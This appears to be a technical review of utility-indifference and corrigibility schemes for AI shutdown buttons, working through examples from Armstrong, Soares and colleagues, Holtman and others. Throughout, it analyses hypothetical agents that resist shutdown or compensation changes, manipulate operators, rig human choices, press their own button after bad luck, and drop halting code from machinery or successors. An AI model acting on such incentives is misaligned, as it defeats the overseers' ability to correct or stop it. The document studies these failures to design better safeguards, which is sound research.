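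Armstrong gives a similar example about backups. An AI values every outcome at 2, except destruction without a backup, which it values at 0. The single compensation is again 1, so destruction is worth 3 with a backup and 1 without. The AI is indifferent to destruction until it discovers that it has no backup. With separate compensations of 0 and 2, the discovery would have made no difference.

The lemma fails if X is correlated with the history. This added example replaces X with the operators' decision to press the button. The agent's plan is equally likely to be working or failing. Continuing is worth 10 if the plan is working and 0 if it is failing, and shutdown is worth 0. A working plan alarms the operators, so they press the button with probability 0.8 if the plan is working and 0.2 if it is failing.

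| Compensation | Average utility if pressed | Average utility if not pressed | Gain from blocking the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if working, 0 if failing | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 in both cases | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first row applies Armstrong's rule to each group separately. The averages differ because a press is evidence that the plan is working, but the agent gains nothing by blocking the press, since the two outcomes are worth the same within each group. The second row applies the formula to both groups together. The plan is working in only a fifth of the unpressed worlds, so their average is 2, and the compensation is also 2. The averages now match, but blocking the press would raise the agent's expected utility by 3, from 2 to 5.

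This affects a check that Armstrong recommends. People may be unable to follow all the distinctions an AI makes, but they can test whether the two averages agree on the coarser sets of worlds they understand. A correct scheme always passes this test when X is independent of the history. In the table, where X depends on the history, the correct scheme fails and the faulty one passes.

### From a quantum event to a human decision

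Armstrong would prefer X to be a quantum measurement, or at least a coin toss in a chaotic environment, rather than an event that is uncertain only because the agent lacks information. One reason is that p then stays constant. The other is that the compensation can become undefined if the agent becomes certain before X that the outcome will be 1. U(E0) is the probability-weighted total of utility in E0 divided by the probability of E0, and both would then be zero. The agent would have to correct the utility of possible worlds using the average utility of impossible ones, which Armstrong warns could cause errors, depending on the implementation.

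A human decision has neither advantage, because an agent that knows its operators well can often forecast what they will do. The scheme can fail even if the agent is not certain of its forecast. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the operators will press the shutdown button. In nine-tenths of the remaining cases, a fire breaks out at the last moment and prevents them from pressing it, and continuing is worth 0. In the other tenth, they change their minds, and continuing is worth 10. Continuing is therefore worth 1 on average when the button is not pressed, so the compensation makes shutdown worth 1 as well. If the agent can talk the operators out of pressing, it gets 10 instead.

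The difficulty remains however the groups are chosen. If they are based on everything up to the decision, including the operators' thoughts, the decision is nearly settled within each group, and the formula approaches zero divided by zero. If they are based only on what the agent has observed, the decision still depends on facts hidden from the agent, and the compensation is wrong, as in the second row of the table. A quantum event avoids both problems because nothing before it predicts its outcome.

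Another commenter on Armstrong's post found a way to exploit the scheme if worlds are grouped by the agent's observations. The agent buys a lottery ticket that gains 99 with probability 1% and loses 1 otherwise, arranges for someone to kill it if the ticket loses, and stops observing the world, so all the outcomes belong to one group. The agent survives only if it wins, so the average over the worlds in which it survives is 99. The compensation makes death worth 99 too, which turns a fair bet into a certain gain. Armstrong replied that the scheme concerns one particular quantum event, and that the ticket has already won or lost by the time it occurs. The losing worlds therefore have their own group, where survival and death are both worth −1. The commenter accepted this, but the reply depends on the quantum event and would not help programmers who replaced that event with a human decision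 and could group worlds only by what the agent had seen.

Some of the information in a human decision can reach the agent early enough to be harmless. For example, the shutdown request that Thorstad discusses comes before the agent chooses whether to tamper with the button. Under Armstrong's scheme, the request is part of the history, so it moves the agent to a different group with its own compensation, and the agent remains indifferent. The scheme cannot adjust the compensation in this way for information that only the button press reveals.

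### Refining the compensation later

Programmers are unlikely to be able to sort all possible worlds into the right groups. Armstrong expects the AI to be much better at this, but calls delegating the task potentially dangerous. Lemma 3.1 helps somewhat, because an AI that can't yet tell two groups apart can use one compensation for their union and replace it with two separate ones later. As long as X is independent of the history, the single compensation is the correct average of the two later ones, so the AI's calculations about the union remain valid. In the coin example, the AI starts with a compensation of 5 and changes it to 10 on heads or 0 on tails.

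The agent may still have a reason to resist the change. Control of the button is worth 2.5 to it under the compensation of 5, but nothing under the refined compensation. An agent that already controls the button would therefore give up as much as 2.5 beforehand to keep its compensation from being refined. This calculation is not Armstrong's, but he raises a related worry in the comments. If an agent changes its utility function whenever new information comes in, others can exploit the inconsistency, and the agent will try to remove the changes as it self-improves. It might also choose to ignore some information.

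These remarks are compatible with the lemma if the programmers fix v for every group in advance and the agent only works out its values more exactly over time. Armstrong also notes that applying the scheme to v a second time changes nothing, since v is already balanced. He thinks that an AI improving itself would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another. The exceptions he mentions include another agent threatening to blow up AIs that have such functions. The AI might also raise the value it places on defecting in worlds where X never happens, and the scheme applies no compensation in those worlds.

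### Distinctions the agent did not have before

The option of refining later assumes that the agent's model already contains the finer groups, with probabilities and utilities attached. An agent may instead find that its model is wrong or incomplete. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies an agent whose utility function refers to a model of the world (its ontology) that it has just replaced. For example, programmers might give an agent a goal about temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and the agent might then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

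De Blanc maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and values the new state accordingly. The method looks for maps in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers there are five. The best of ten computer searches matched the two right ends to each other and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models.

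An old compensation may be wrong even when the goal translates perfectly. Suppose, as an added example, that the agent is at the left end with three moves left. Finishing at the right end is worth 1, and anything else, including shutdown, is worth 0. In the four-place corridor it needs three moves to get there, so the raw gap is 1 and the compensation is 1. In the five-place corridor it needs four moves, so continuing is worth 0. If it keeps the old compensation, its residual gap is +1 and it wants the button pressed.

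The agent should therefore translate its original utility function first and then calculate new compensations in the new model. Proposition 2.2 still holds there, because its arithmetic works for any utility function and any grouping in which both outcomes of X have positive probability. Lemma 3.1 also holds if X is independent of the newly discovered distinctions, which is reasonable to assume for a quantum event but not for a human decision. However, the proof of Theorem 2.3 covers only evidence that eliminates groups, not discoveries that replace them.

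New compensations also require new probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, define a state as a list of the consequence that each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If a decision maker discovers a third act, each state splits in two, making eight. If the decision maker instead discovers a third consequence, the four old states remain and there are five new ones. In both cases, Karni and Vierø derive from axioms about preferences that the old states should keep their relative probabilities. The axioms do not determine how much probability the new states receive, or how an old state's probability divides among its parts.

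That freedom can upset a compensation. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) gives an example in which a state with probability 2/3 splits into parts with probabilities 1/2 and 1/6. If the compensation in the old state was 10 and the raw gaps in the two parts turn out to be 12 and 4, their weighted average is 10, so the agent is still indifferent until it learns which part it is in. But the rule would equally allow probabilities of 1/3 and 1/3, which make the average 8 and the residual gap +2. This could not happen with ordinary evidence, because the agent's model would already have included the probabilities of the parts and the average over them.

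When an agent discovers new states, the residual gaps still balance across the old states but may not balance overall. Suppose that, in the coin example with a fixed compensation of 5, the agent realises that there is a 10% chance of a third result, in which continuing is worth 25. If heads and tails remain equally likely, their residual gaps still cancel. The third result has a residual gap of 5 − 25 = −20, so the overall gap is 0.1 × −20 = −2, and the agent has an incentive to prevent the press.

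Philosophers dispute whether the old ratios should stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who thinks that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the difficulty of its language might vary. Since the cinema's owner is simple-minded, the language is probably easy, which suggests a thriller. The odds between the old states have shifted, although no new state has been added from outside. If a similar realisation moved an agent's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.7 without the agent observing anything, the fixed compensation would leave a gap of −2.

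*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* contains a harder pair of cases. In the first, a guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it must be the landlord or Bob, the tenant, then realises that there may be a second tenant. It seems reasonable for the guest to become more confident that the singer is a tenant. In the second, someone who believes that the tails side of a ten-pence coin always shows a lion learns that it sometimes shows Stonehenge. The cases have the same formal structure, but the discovery about the coin shouldn't make heads less likely. A restricted version of Karni and Vierø's rule allows the right answer about the tenants, but it would also let the probability of heads fall to 0.4. The fixed compensation would then leave a gap of +1.

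Statewise indifference is less exposed to this dispute. If the residual gap is zero in every old state, changing the odds between those states can't create an overall gap, so the agent needs new compensations only for states that have split or appeared. An agent could also prepare by reserving a state for possibilities it hasn't thought of. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the view that awareness grows only by drawing finer distinctions among possibilities one already had, which would make such a state legitimate. Schipper gives the example of someone drawing balls from an urn who assigns probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some new colour. The programmers could attach a compensation to the new colour, but they would be guessing the average raw gap over possibilities that nobody has yet described, and they could turn out to be wrong once a green ball is drawn.

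## The 2015 balancing term and the coin that presses the button

Armstrong's 2010 scheme ties the compensation to a random event that cannot be predicted in advance. Soares and colleagues tie it to the button press itself and base the amount on the agent's own expectations, so the agent can change the amount through its actions. In one of their examples, an agent that stands to gain from a coin toss doubles its expected utility by building a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

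### Deriving the balancing term

In the model, the agent takes an action a1, makes one observation, and then takes a final action a2. The observation shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and it may include other information, such as the result of a coin toss. The agent assigns a probability to each observation given each a1, so a1 can affect both the chance of a press and the circumstances in which one happens.

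The programmers supply a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The agent's combined utility is U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a1) if there is one. The compensation f(a1) must make the two cases equally good on average, whatever a1 is:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | press; a1].

Once the agent has chosen a1, f(a1) is a constant and can move outside the expectation, which leaves

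f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

Soares and colleagues describe this as a bonus and a penalty. The bonus removes the agent's motive to prevent a press by giving it the normal utility it would have had without one. The penalty subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes its motive to cause a press.

One can work out the agent's final actions before calculating f, so the definition is not circular. The expectations in it do depend on the final action, which depends on the combined utility, which contains f. But after a press f(a1) is only a constant, so U_S alone decides the final action, whatever the value of f.

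Unlike a number that the programmers fix at the start, f can adjust if the agent wins the lottery, at least to the extent that the agent's fortunes depend on a1. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues add that an agent with many actions and observations would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. They treat this as a technicality, but it matters for the coin.

### Before and after a press

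Four theorems describe how such an agent behaves. By Theorem 3, an agent that observes a press acts as a pure U_S-maximiser would, so it shuts down. The theorem follows from the argument about circularity.

Theorem 4 concerns the choice of a1. The normal utility the agent expects if there is no press is v_N(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1]. In that case, the expected combined utility is v_N(a1) by definition. If there is a press, it is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1), which also equals v_N(a1) by the formula for f. The overall expected utility is therefore v_N(a1) however likely a press is, so the agent picks the action with the highest v_N.

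The agent will therefore not give up any normal utility merely to change the chance of a press. In the earlier example, deceiving the programmers raised the agent's expected utility by 3.1. With the balancing term, deception lowers expected utility from 10 to 9, because the only remaining effect is the utility lost in deceiving them.

Theorem 5 restates this as a claim about behaviour. Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes there will be no press, and if the button is not pressed, it continues to act like a U_N-maximiser. This belief causes a problem, even though the behaviour sounds like what the programmers wanted, because an agent that is sure there will be no press can draw conclusions from this about everything connected with the button.

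Carey and Everitt work out what else must be true for the design to keep people in control. They prove that, with a suitable U_S, the agent shuts down whenever it receives the instruction and leaves its overseer able to give that instruction, provided that four conditions hold:

1. Every plan that is best on the assumption of no shutdown instruction leaves the overseer vigilant, meaning sure to ask for shutdown whenever it would be better given what they know.
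2. Every such plan also leaves the agent able to obey.
3. Both possible instructions have a positive probability under every policy.
4. Shutting down never leaves the overseer worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

These are strong assumptions, and the design gives the agent no reason to make any of them true. The theorem about successors shows how easily the agent might violate the condition about being able to obey.

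### Machinery that will not stop

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and must write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could make the software halt the machines safely after a button press, but Theorem 6 shows that it will not give up any normal utility to do so. If one action is better than another by any amount under U_N, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is under U_S.

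Suppose, with figures added here for illustration, that an agent with obedient machinery expects 10 under U_N if there is no press and 0 under U_S if there is, so the balancing term f is 10. Leaving out the halting code saves a little effort, which raises the U_N figure to 10.01, but the machines then keep running after a press, which lowers the U_S figure to −1,000. f rises to 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01. After a press the agent now gets −1,000 + 1,010.01 = 10.01, slightly more than the 10 it got with obedient machinery, because f offsets the entire loss under U_S.

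Arbital concludes from this that one should "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". An agent of this kind behaves as though U_N were its whole utility function, so it would also drop its own shutdown code for a slight gain.

Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the problem with the coin, because the refund is central to the balancing technique. It also shows that the desiderata conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the press cannot also give up normal utility to keep its successors obedient. Demanding obedience above all else would not help either, since the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, disputes part of this diagnosis and attributes the problem partly to a model that places the agent's utility function outside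 the world, where nothing can alter it and the agent has no need to protect it.

### The coin and the arm

The coin is the one from the start, worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails under U_N. The agent can either watch the toss or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Building the arm does not itself lower the agent's utility.

If the agent watches, the press is independent of the coin. Heads is as likely as tails when there is no press, so v_N is 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so v_N is 10. By Theorem 4, the agent builds the arm, and it would give up as much as 5 units of utility to be able to build it.

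The agent knows that half the time the coin will land tails and the arm will press the button. But f is then 10, so the agent receives 10 in a state where continuing would have brought nothing, which makes the arm worthwhile by the agent's own utility function.

The next calculation compares the 2015 term with the two compensations from the first coin example, a fixed 5 and one that depends on how the coin lands. It was added for this report and does not come from Soares and colleagues.

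| Compensation | Watching | Building the arm | Gain from the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 term | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 on heads, 0 on tails | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The gains in the lower two rows equal what the device for controlling the press was worth in the first coin example. The gain under the 2015 term is 2.5 higher than under the fixed compensation, because the arm also raises the compensation from 5 to 10 and the agent collects it half the time.

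The difference grows as heads becomes less likely. If heads has a probability of 1%, watching is worth 0.1. With a fixed compensation of 0.1, the arm raises this to 0.199, nearly double. With the 2015 term, the arm is still worth 10, a hundredfold increase. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the unpressed cases are all tails and the agent expects 0. It would accept a loss of up to 5 to have that arm removed.

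### Why the average moves

In this model the agent sees the coin and the button in the same observation. The balancing term depends only on a1, so it can't vary with the coin. Instead it averages over the coin's outcomes, counting only the cases where the button isn't pressed. Those cases are an even mixture of heads and tails if the agent watches, but all heads if it uses the arm.

The residual gaps show the fault. If the agent watches, they are −5 on heads and +5 on tails, with a mean of 0, as with any fixed compensation of 5. If it builds the arm, they are 0 on heads and +10 on tails, with a mean of +5. Yet the condition that defines f still holds, because the combined utility averages 10 with or without a press. The same thing happened when a working plan alarmed the operators.

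The theorem about incomplete markets does not cover this failure, because here the agent chooses which states go into the average.

The footnote about partial histories suggests a remedy. If the coin lands one step before the press, its result is part of the history, and heads and tails each get their own balancing term. But if the arm never fails, tails always leads to a press, so there is no unpressed case to average over and f is undefined. An arm that occasionally jams at random solves this. When the coin lands tails and the arm jams, continuing is worth 0, so f is 0 on tails and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

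But the agent might choose when the arm jams. Suppose that after tails it also holds a ticket with a 1% chance of paying 10, and it wires the arm to spare the button only if the ticket wins. If the ticket's result arrives together with the press, every unpressed case after tails is a winning one, f is 10 again, and the whole arrangement is worth 10. A finer history shifts the problem to whatever the agent learns at the same moment as the press. (The ticket, like the jamming arm, is an added example.)

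### A simulated car factory

Holtman tested the 2015 term in a simulation where an agent runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can make ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. People can press a button to stop petrol car production. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, while each electric car always earns 1. The agent can also make nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its effort lobbying for an earlier or later press.

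The agent in this simulation predicts its world perfectly, so it is often certain that a press is coming. The bonus in f is then undefined, because it assumes no press. Holtman had the simulator use zero instead, and the agent lobbied to delay the press at every level of lobbying power he tried.

He then dropped both conditions and replaced the term with the difference between the two expectations given the last action. The agent behaved well when lobbying was weak. When lobbying was strong, the agent lobbied for an earlier press, because the new term rescores the last action under both reward functions. Nine petrol cars earn 18 under one function and −18 under the other, so the press gave the agent an unearned bonus of 36. The agent valued future rewards less than immediate ones, so it preferred to get the bonus sooner.

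He also built the arm. At one step the agent could gamble, making 20 cars if it won and none if it lost, with the arm pressing the button after a loss. Holtman varied the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7:

- With no compensation, the agent gambled only at 0.7, since a loss would also cut short its petrol production.
- With the 2015 term, it gambled at every probability, including 0.3.
- With a compensation worked out from the state of the world at the moment of the press, it gambled at 0.6 and 0.7 and was indifferent at 0.5.

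The last agent considers only the odds, as predicted in the bottom row of the coin table. Holtman still counts its behaviour at 0.5 and above as a failure, because the agent may cause its own shutdown. However, the agent builds the arm only because the arm comes with the gamble. If it could take the same gamble without the arm, and building the arm had any downside for the agent, it would not build it.

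### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the coin problem to a standard complaint in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory recommends the act that does most to improve it. Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that causal theorists object to the evidential theory because it favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Similarly, the agent with the arm treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as though the commitment prevented the bad luck.

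The comparison is only partly accurate. An evidential decision theorist who cared about U_N would not build the arm, because building it is not evidence that the coin will land heads. The 2015 agent builds it because its balancing term is calculated on the assumption that the button is not pressed, and once the arm exists, the absence of a press is conclusive evidence of heads.

The coin and the arm are harmless, but the same incentive gives the agent a reason to influence people. It might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things go worse than it expected, so that the programmers press the button. If the programmers tend to shut it down when things go unusually well by the standard of its flawed goals, it has a reason to change the programmers.

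With the alarmed operators, the agent expects a utility of 2 under the 2015 term, because its plan is working in only a fifth of the cases where the button isn't pressed. If it could reverse the operators' reactions, so that failure alarmed them and success reassured them, the plan would be working in four-fifths of those cases and the agent would expect 8. It would therefore sacrifice up to 6 units of utility to manipulate them, even though this would not make the plan any more likely to work.

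Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might help, and leave the details to later work. Arbital describes a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, which Carey and Everitt define as causal indifference. The agent evaluates U_N as though someone had intervened to keep the button unpressed, and U_S as though someone had intervened to press it, then adds the two. Imagining these interventions gives the agent no evidence about the coin. With or without the arm, the coin lands heads half the time and U_N averages 5, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. The agent also has a reason to write obedient software for its machinery, because the sum includes the case where the button is pressed.

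According to Arbital, an agent built this way might misbehave because it ignores the real correlations between the button and everything else, and so gives the actual world little or no probability. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which both designs fail because an agent with no motive to influence the instruction can still influence it as a side effect. Manipulating the overseer happens to serve the agent's ordinary goal, and it sometimes stops the overseer from asking for a shutdown they would want. Both agents manipulate the overseer and then obey whatever instruction they receive. The overseer's expected utility is −1/4, and they would have done no worse by having the agent shut down.

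### A lottery ticket and a choice of goals

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, starts from a weakness of existing indifference methods. They can leave an AI indifferent between a world in which people change its goal and one in which they try and fail. This is an odd pair to balance, because people whose attempt has just failed will panic and try again. He would rather make the AI indifferent to what people choose, and he uses a lottery to show why that is difficult.

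People will give the AI one of two equally likely goals, u or v. The AI holds a ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If it wins, the AI can invest the winnings after the choice and raise whichever goal people chose to a value of 1. If it loses, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. So the expected value is 0.1 if people choose u, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if they choose v. If the AI doesn't interfere with the choice, it expects the average of these, 0.325.

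An uncompensated AI would get 0.55 by forcing people to choose v. A compensation that makes v worth as much as u removes this motive, but the AI can still do better by arranging for people to choose u if and only if the ticket wins. Whenever they choose u, it is worth 1, so the compensation makes v worth 1 too, and the AI expects 1 in total. This is the same strategy as in the example of the coin and the arm, with a winning ticket in place of heads.

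Armstrong also considers correcting for any change in the probabilities, so that each goal keeps its original weight of one half. The trick still works, since the AI then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Arbital gives an example in which an AI always treats the chance of a press as 25%. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the AI commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then behaves as though it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

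One might instead require the assumed chance of a press to match the true chance. In Arbital's example, there may then be no stable choice. If the AI plans to press after a strike, the true chance of a press is 99%. If it assumes 99%, it does better to plan on pressing after a miss, which makes the true chance 1%. If it then assumes 1%, it does better to plan on pressing after a strike, and the cycle repeats.

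Armstrong explains the problem by noting that rigging the choice moves probability in both directions. In 45% of cases the ticket loses and people who would have chosen u choose v instead. In another 5% the ticket wins and people who would have chosen v choose u. A correction based on the total accounts only for the net shift of 40% towards v, and ignores that the ticket loses in the first group and wins in the second.

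### Stratified indifference

Stratified indifference is meant to undo each of these shifts separately. Armstrong's original version sorts the possible cases into strata according to the final values that u and v would have if the AI took some default action, such as doing nothing. Each stratum keeps the probability p with which people would have chosen u in it by default. If the AI's action changes the values in that stratum to u′ and v′, the stratum scores

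p u′ + (1 − p) v′.

The formula as Armstrong first printed it has a minus sign between the two terms. His own arithmetic adds them, and only addition gives his results. For the lottery the calculation is as follows:

| Values of u and v by default | Probability | Chance that people choose u | Score by default | Score if the AI rigs the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 (ticket loses) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
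| 1 and 0.5 (ticket wins, people choose u) | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 (ticket wins, people choose v) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.325 | 0.3 |

Only the third stratum changes. Without the rigging, people would have chosen v and the AI would have raised v to 1. With it, they choose u, so the AI uses its winnings to raise u and v stays at 0.5. The scheme still scores this stratum by v, so the AI loses by interfering. Armstrong's simpler version from May 2017 sorts cases only by what people would have chosen under the default action, and it gives the same values, 0.3 against 0.325.

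Sorting by final values solves the problem of the moving average. Within a stratum, each goal has the same value in every case, so the agent has no lucky cases to separate from unlucky ones. In a further calculation added here, applying the scheme to the coin means the agent gains nothing by using the arm. Suppose operators would press the button with probability 0.2 if the agent only watched, and that shutdown is worth 0. Heads and tails are then separate strata, each giving U_N a weight of 0.8, so watching is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. Using the arm changes neither the coin nor the weights, so it is also worth 4.

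Under the scheme, the agent still cares about some of what accompanies a choice, as Armstrong intended. He compares the rigged lottery with an action that raises u directly from 0.1 to 1, lowers v from 0.55 to 0.5, and independently cuts the chance that people choose u to 0.1. As with the rigged lottery, people choose u a tenth of the time, u is worth 1 when they do, and v is worth 0.5 when they don't. But the action scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, far above the default of 0.325, because it makes u worth 1 even when people don't choose it. The rigging only matched the choice of u with a win that would have happened anyway. This difference in scores seems right, since an agent that could never gain from improving its prospects would be useless.

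*The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* describes another case, which fits indifference less well. One chance event decides which goal people choose, and another decides which goal is worth 1 and which is worth 0. By default, the two events are correlated so that people always choose the worthless goal. The AI can't influence either event, but it can raise its score from 0 to 1 by reversing the correlation, so that people always choose the goal worth 1. The post describes this as sensible behaviour, much like waiting to learn which goal people want and then pursuing it, but acknowledges that the scheme wasn't supposed to produce it. The agent has a strong incentive to change how people's choice relates to other events, even though it has none to change the choice itself.

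The dependence on a default action is a more serious problem for a shutdown button. Armstrong acknowledges that the AI's incentives depend on what people would have chosen if it had taken the default action, not on what they actually choose. It has an incentive to find out what they would have chosen, but no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism people use to choose.

In a comment on the post, Taylor wrote that people would rarely switch off an AI that did nothing, so the scheme would give shutdown almost no weight. She imagined that operators are either patient or impatient, and that only impatient ones would shut down an idle AI. The AI would try to work out which kind it had, and would shut down only for the impatient kind. If its own alarming behaviour led patient operators to press the button, it would sometimes ignore them. Armstrong agreed that the scheme would work this way.

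## Rewards tied to events the agent cannot influence

Compensation has to match the raw gap, which changes with what the agent learns and does. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe methods that don't require this match. The agent still pursues one reward if some event happens and another if it doesn't, as with a shutdown button, but the programmers choose an event whose probability the agent cannot change. The agent may prefer one reward to the other, but it cannot act on that preference.

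### Biasable and unbiasable events

A policy is a rule that picks an action after every history. An event is unbiasable if, starting from any given history, every policy gives it the same probability, and biasable otherwise. A press of an ordinary shutdown button is biasable, because the agent can hold back the operator's hand. A coin that the agent can't reach is unbiasable. (Armstrong and O'Rourke's own word is "unriggable", which a later paper uses for a property of learning.)

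The agent can still learn about an unbiasable event. For example, a reliable witness might raise the agent's probability that the coin landed heads from 0.5 to 0.8. But whatever the agent does, including looking for a witness, its later probability must on average equal its current one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke define a compound reward for such events. With two events it is

R = I₀R₀ + I₁R₁,

where I₀ is 1 if the first event happened and 0 if it didn't, and likewise for I₁. If the complete history leaves the matter open, the indicator is the event's probability instead. When the events are biasable, an agent with this reward will try to bring about whichever event comes with the easier reward.

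In their example, a robot works at the door of a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and two-thirds look their age. The robot gives each person a wristband, refuses them one, or asks for ID. A human then checks the ID of 1% of the people and corrects any mistake. The robot loses 1 point each time it asks for ID and 1 point for each mistake the human catches. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for each drink it serves to someone without one.

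With only the rewards at the door, the robot would give wristbands to people who look old enough. With only the rewards at the bar, it would serve people who have wristbands. With both, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

### Two ways to replace a biasable event

The policy counterfactual replaces the event with whether it would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. In the example, the default is to check everyone's ID, so the new event is whether the person would have a wristband if the robot had followed that default. This depends only on the person's age, which the robot cannot change. In general, the new event's probability is an average over the possible starting states, weighted by how likely each is given the history. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the new event is always unbiasable, since the agent's actual policy does not appear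 in the formula.

With a shutdown button, the agent would pursue whichever goal people would have chosen if it had followed the default. An actual press would matter to the agent only as evidence of what people would have chosen in that case. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the method is unsuitable when people are meant to control the agent in the actual world. Taylor makes a similar complaint about stratified indifference.

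The causal counterfactual keeps the link to the actual event, X. It adds two unbiasable events, Y₁ and Y₀, and pays I_{Y₀}R₀ + I_{Y₁}R₁ under three conditions:

1. The probability of Y₁ is never higher than the lowest probability that any policy could give X, and the same holds for Y₀ and the absence of X.
2. Y₀ is independent of the reward R₀, and Y₁ is independent of R₁.
3. At every history, Y₀ or Y₁ still has some chance of being true.

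If X becomes certain, whatever the agent does next, the first condition makes Y₀ impossible, so only the R₁ term is left. By the second condition, this term is the expected value of R₁ multiplied by a number that the agent can't change, so the agent maximises R₁. If the absence of X becomes certain, the agent maximises R₀ by the same argument.

At the concert, Y₀ is the event that a human checks someone old enough, who always gets a wristband, and Y₁ is the event that a human checks someone too young, who never gets one. Giving a minor a wristband would increase sales only if no human checked that person, and such cases no longer count toward the reward.

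The paper's example is about having a wristband, but its definition pairs Y₁ with X, so X must mean not having one. This switch appears only in an appendix. The reward labels also differ between the two counterfactuals, since the policy counterfactual attaches R₀ to the event happening, while the causal counterfactual attaches R₁.

In the following table, the figures in the top row are Armstrong and O'Rourke's and the others are added calculations from their model.

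| Reward for drinks depends on | Wristbands for those who look old enough | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The actual wristband | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| What an ID check would have shown | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| The rare human checks | 0.0017 | 0 |

Both methods remove the motive to hand out extra wristbands. The figures in the bottom row are small because the robot earns reward from drinks only in the 1% of cases that a human checks.

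### A button with two hidden triggers

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* applies the causal method to a shutdown button. A hidden three-sided die has a small probability ε of landing on a and the same probability of landing on b. If it lands on a, an invisible mechanism keeps the button from going down. If it lands on b, the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility is

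½[a]U_N + ½[b]U_S,

where [a] is 1 if the die landed on a and 0 otherwise, U_N is the normal utility function and U_S rewards shutdown. A rare quantum event could take the place of the die.

Programmers could easily attach the two utility functions to the wrong triggers. A press shows that the blocking trigger did not fire, so the only remaining case that matters to the agent is the one where the mechanism pushed the button. U_S must therefore be attached to that case. If the programmers swapped the functions, the agent would carry on after a press and shut down when nobody pressed.

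Before the time when the button might be pressed, the agent maximises the average of U_N and U_S. It gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it sees whether the button has been pressed, and then obeys. It has no reason to press the button or guard it, because physical force makes no difference in the cases that matter to it.

This indifference survives news that would upset a fixed compensation. In the coin example, an agent with a fixed compensation of 5 wants to prevent a press once it sees heads. An agent with the hidden triggers can see heads, learn that continuing is worth 10, and still gain nothing by guarding the button. If the blocking trigger fires, the button stays up anyway, and if the pressing trigger fires, it goes down anyway. No news about the value of continuing can change this, since there is no compensation for the news to make wrong. (The comparison is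 an added one.)

The post describes two ways the design fails. One is that the agent makes bad bets. It ignores the likely case in which the button works normally, so it acts as though a press were unrelated to whether the operators wanted one. Suppose, for example, that ε is 0.001, that the operators want to press half the time, and that someone offers the agent a bet whose stakes count equally under U_N and U_S. The agent wins 10 if the button's position conflicts with the operators' wishes and loses 9 if it matches them. The agent treats a conflict as 50% likely, so it accepts. The actual chance of a conflict is one in a thousand, so the agent loses about 9 on average.

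The other failure is more dangerous. If operators press the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the agent some other way, perhaps with bombs. The button fails like this when the blocking trigger fires while they want a shutdown. The agent cares a great deal about such cases, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand into not resisting after a failed press. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem doesn't cover this situation because its second condition requires the trigger and the reward to be independent, and the bombs make U_N lower when the blocking trigger fires.

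The same reasoning implies a third failure, which the post doesn't mention. The agent has no reason to keep the ordinary button working. The wire between the operator's finger and the off switch matters only when neither trigger fires, so the agent would remove it for any slight benefit, as long as the hidden mechanism could still move the button.

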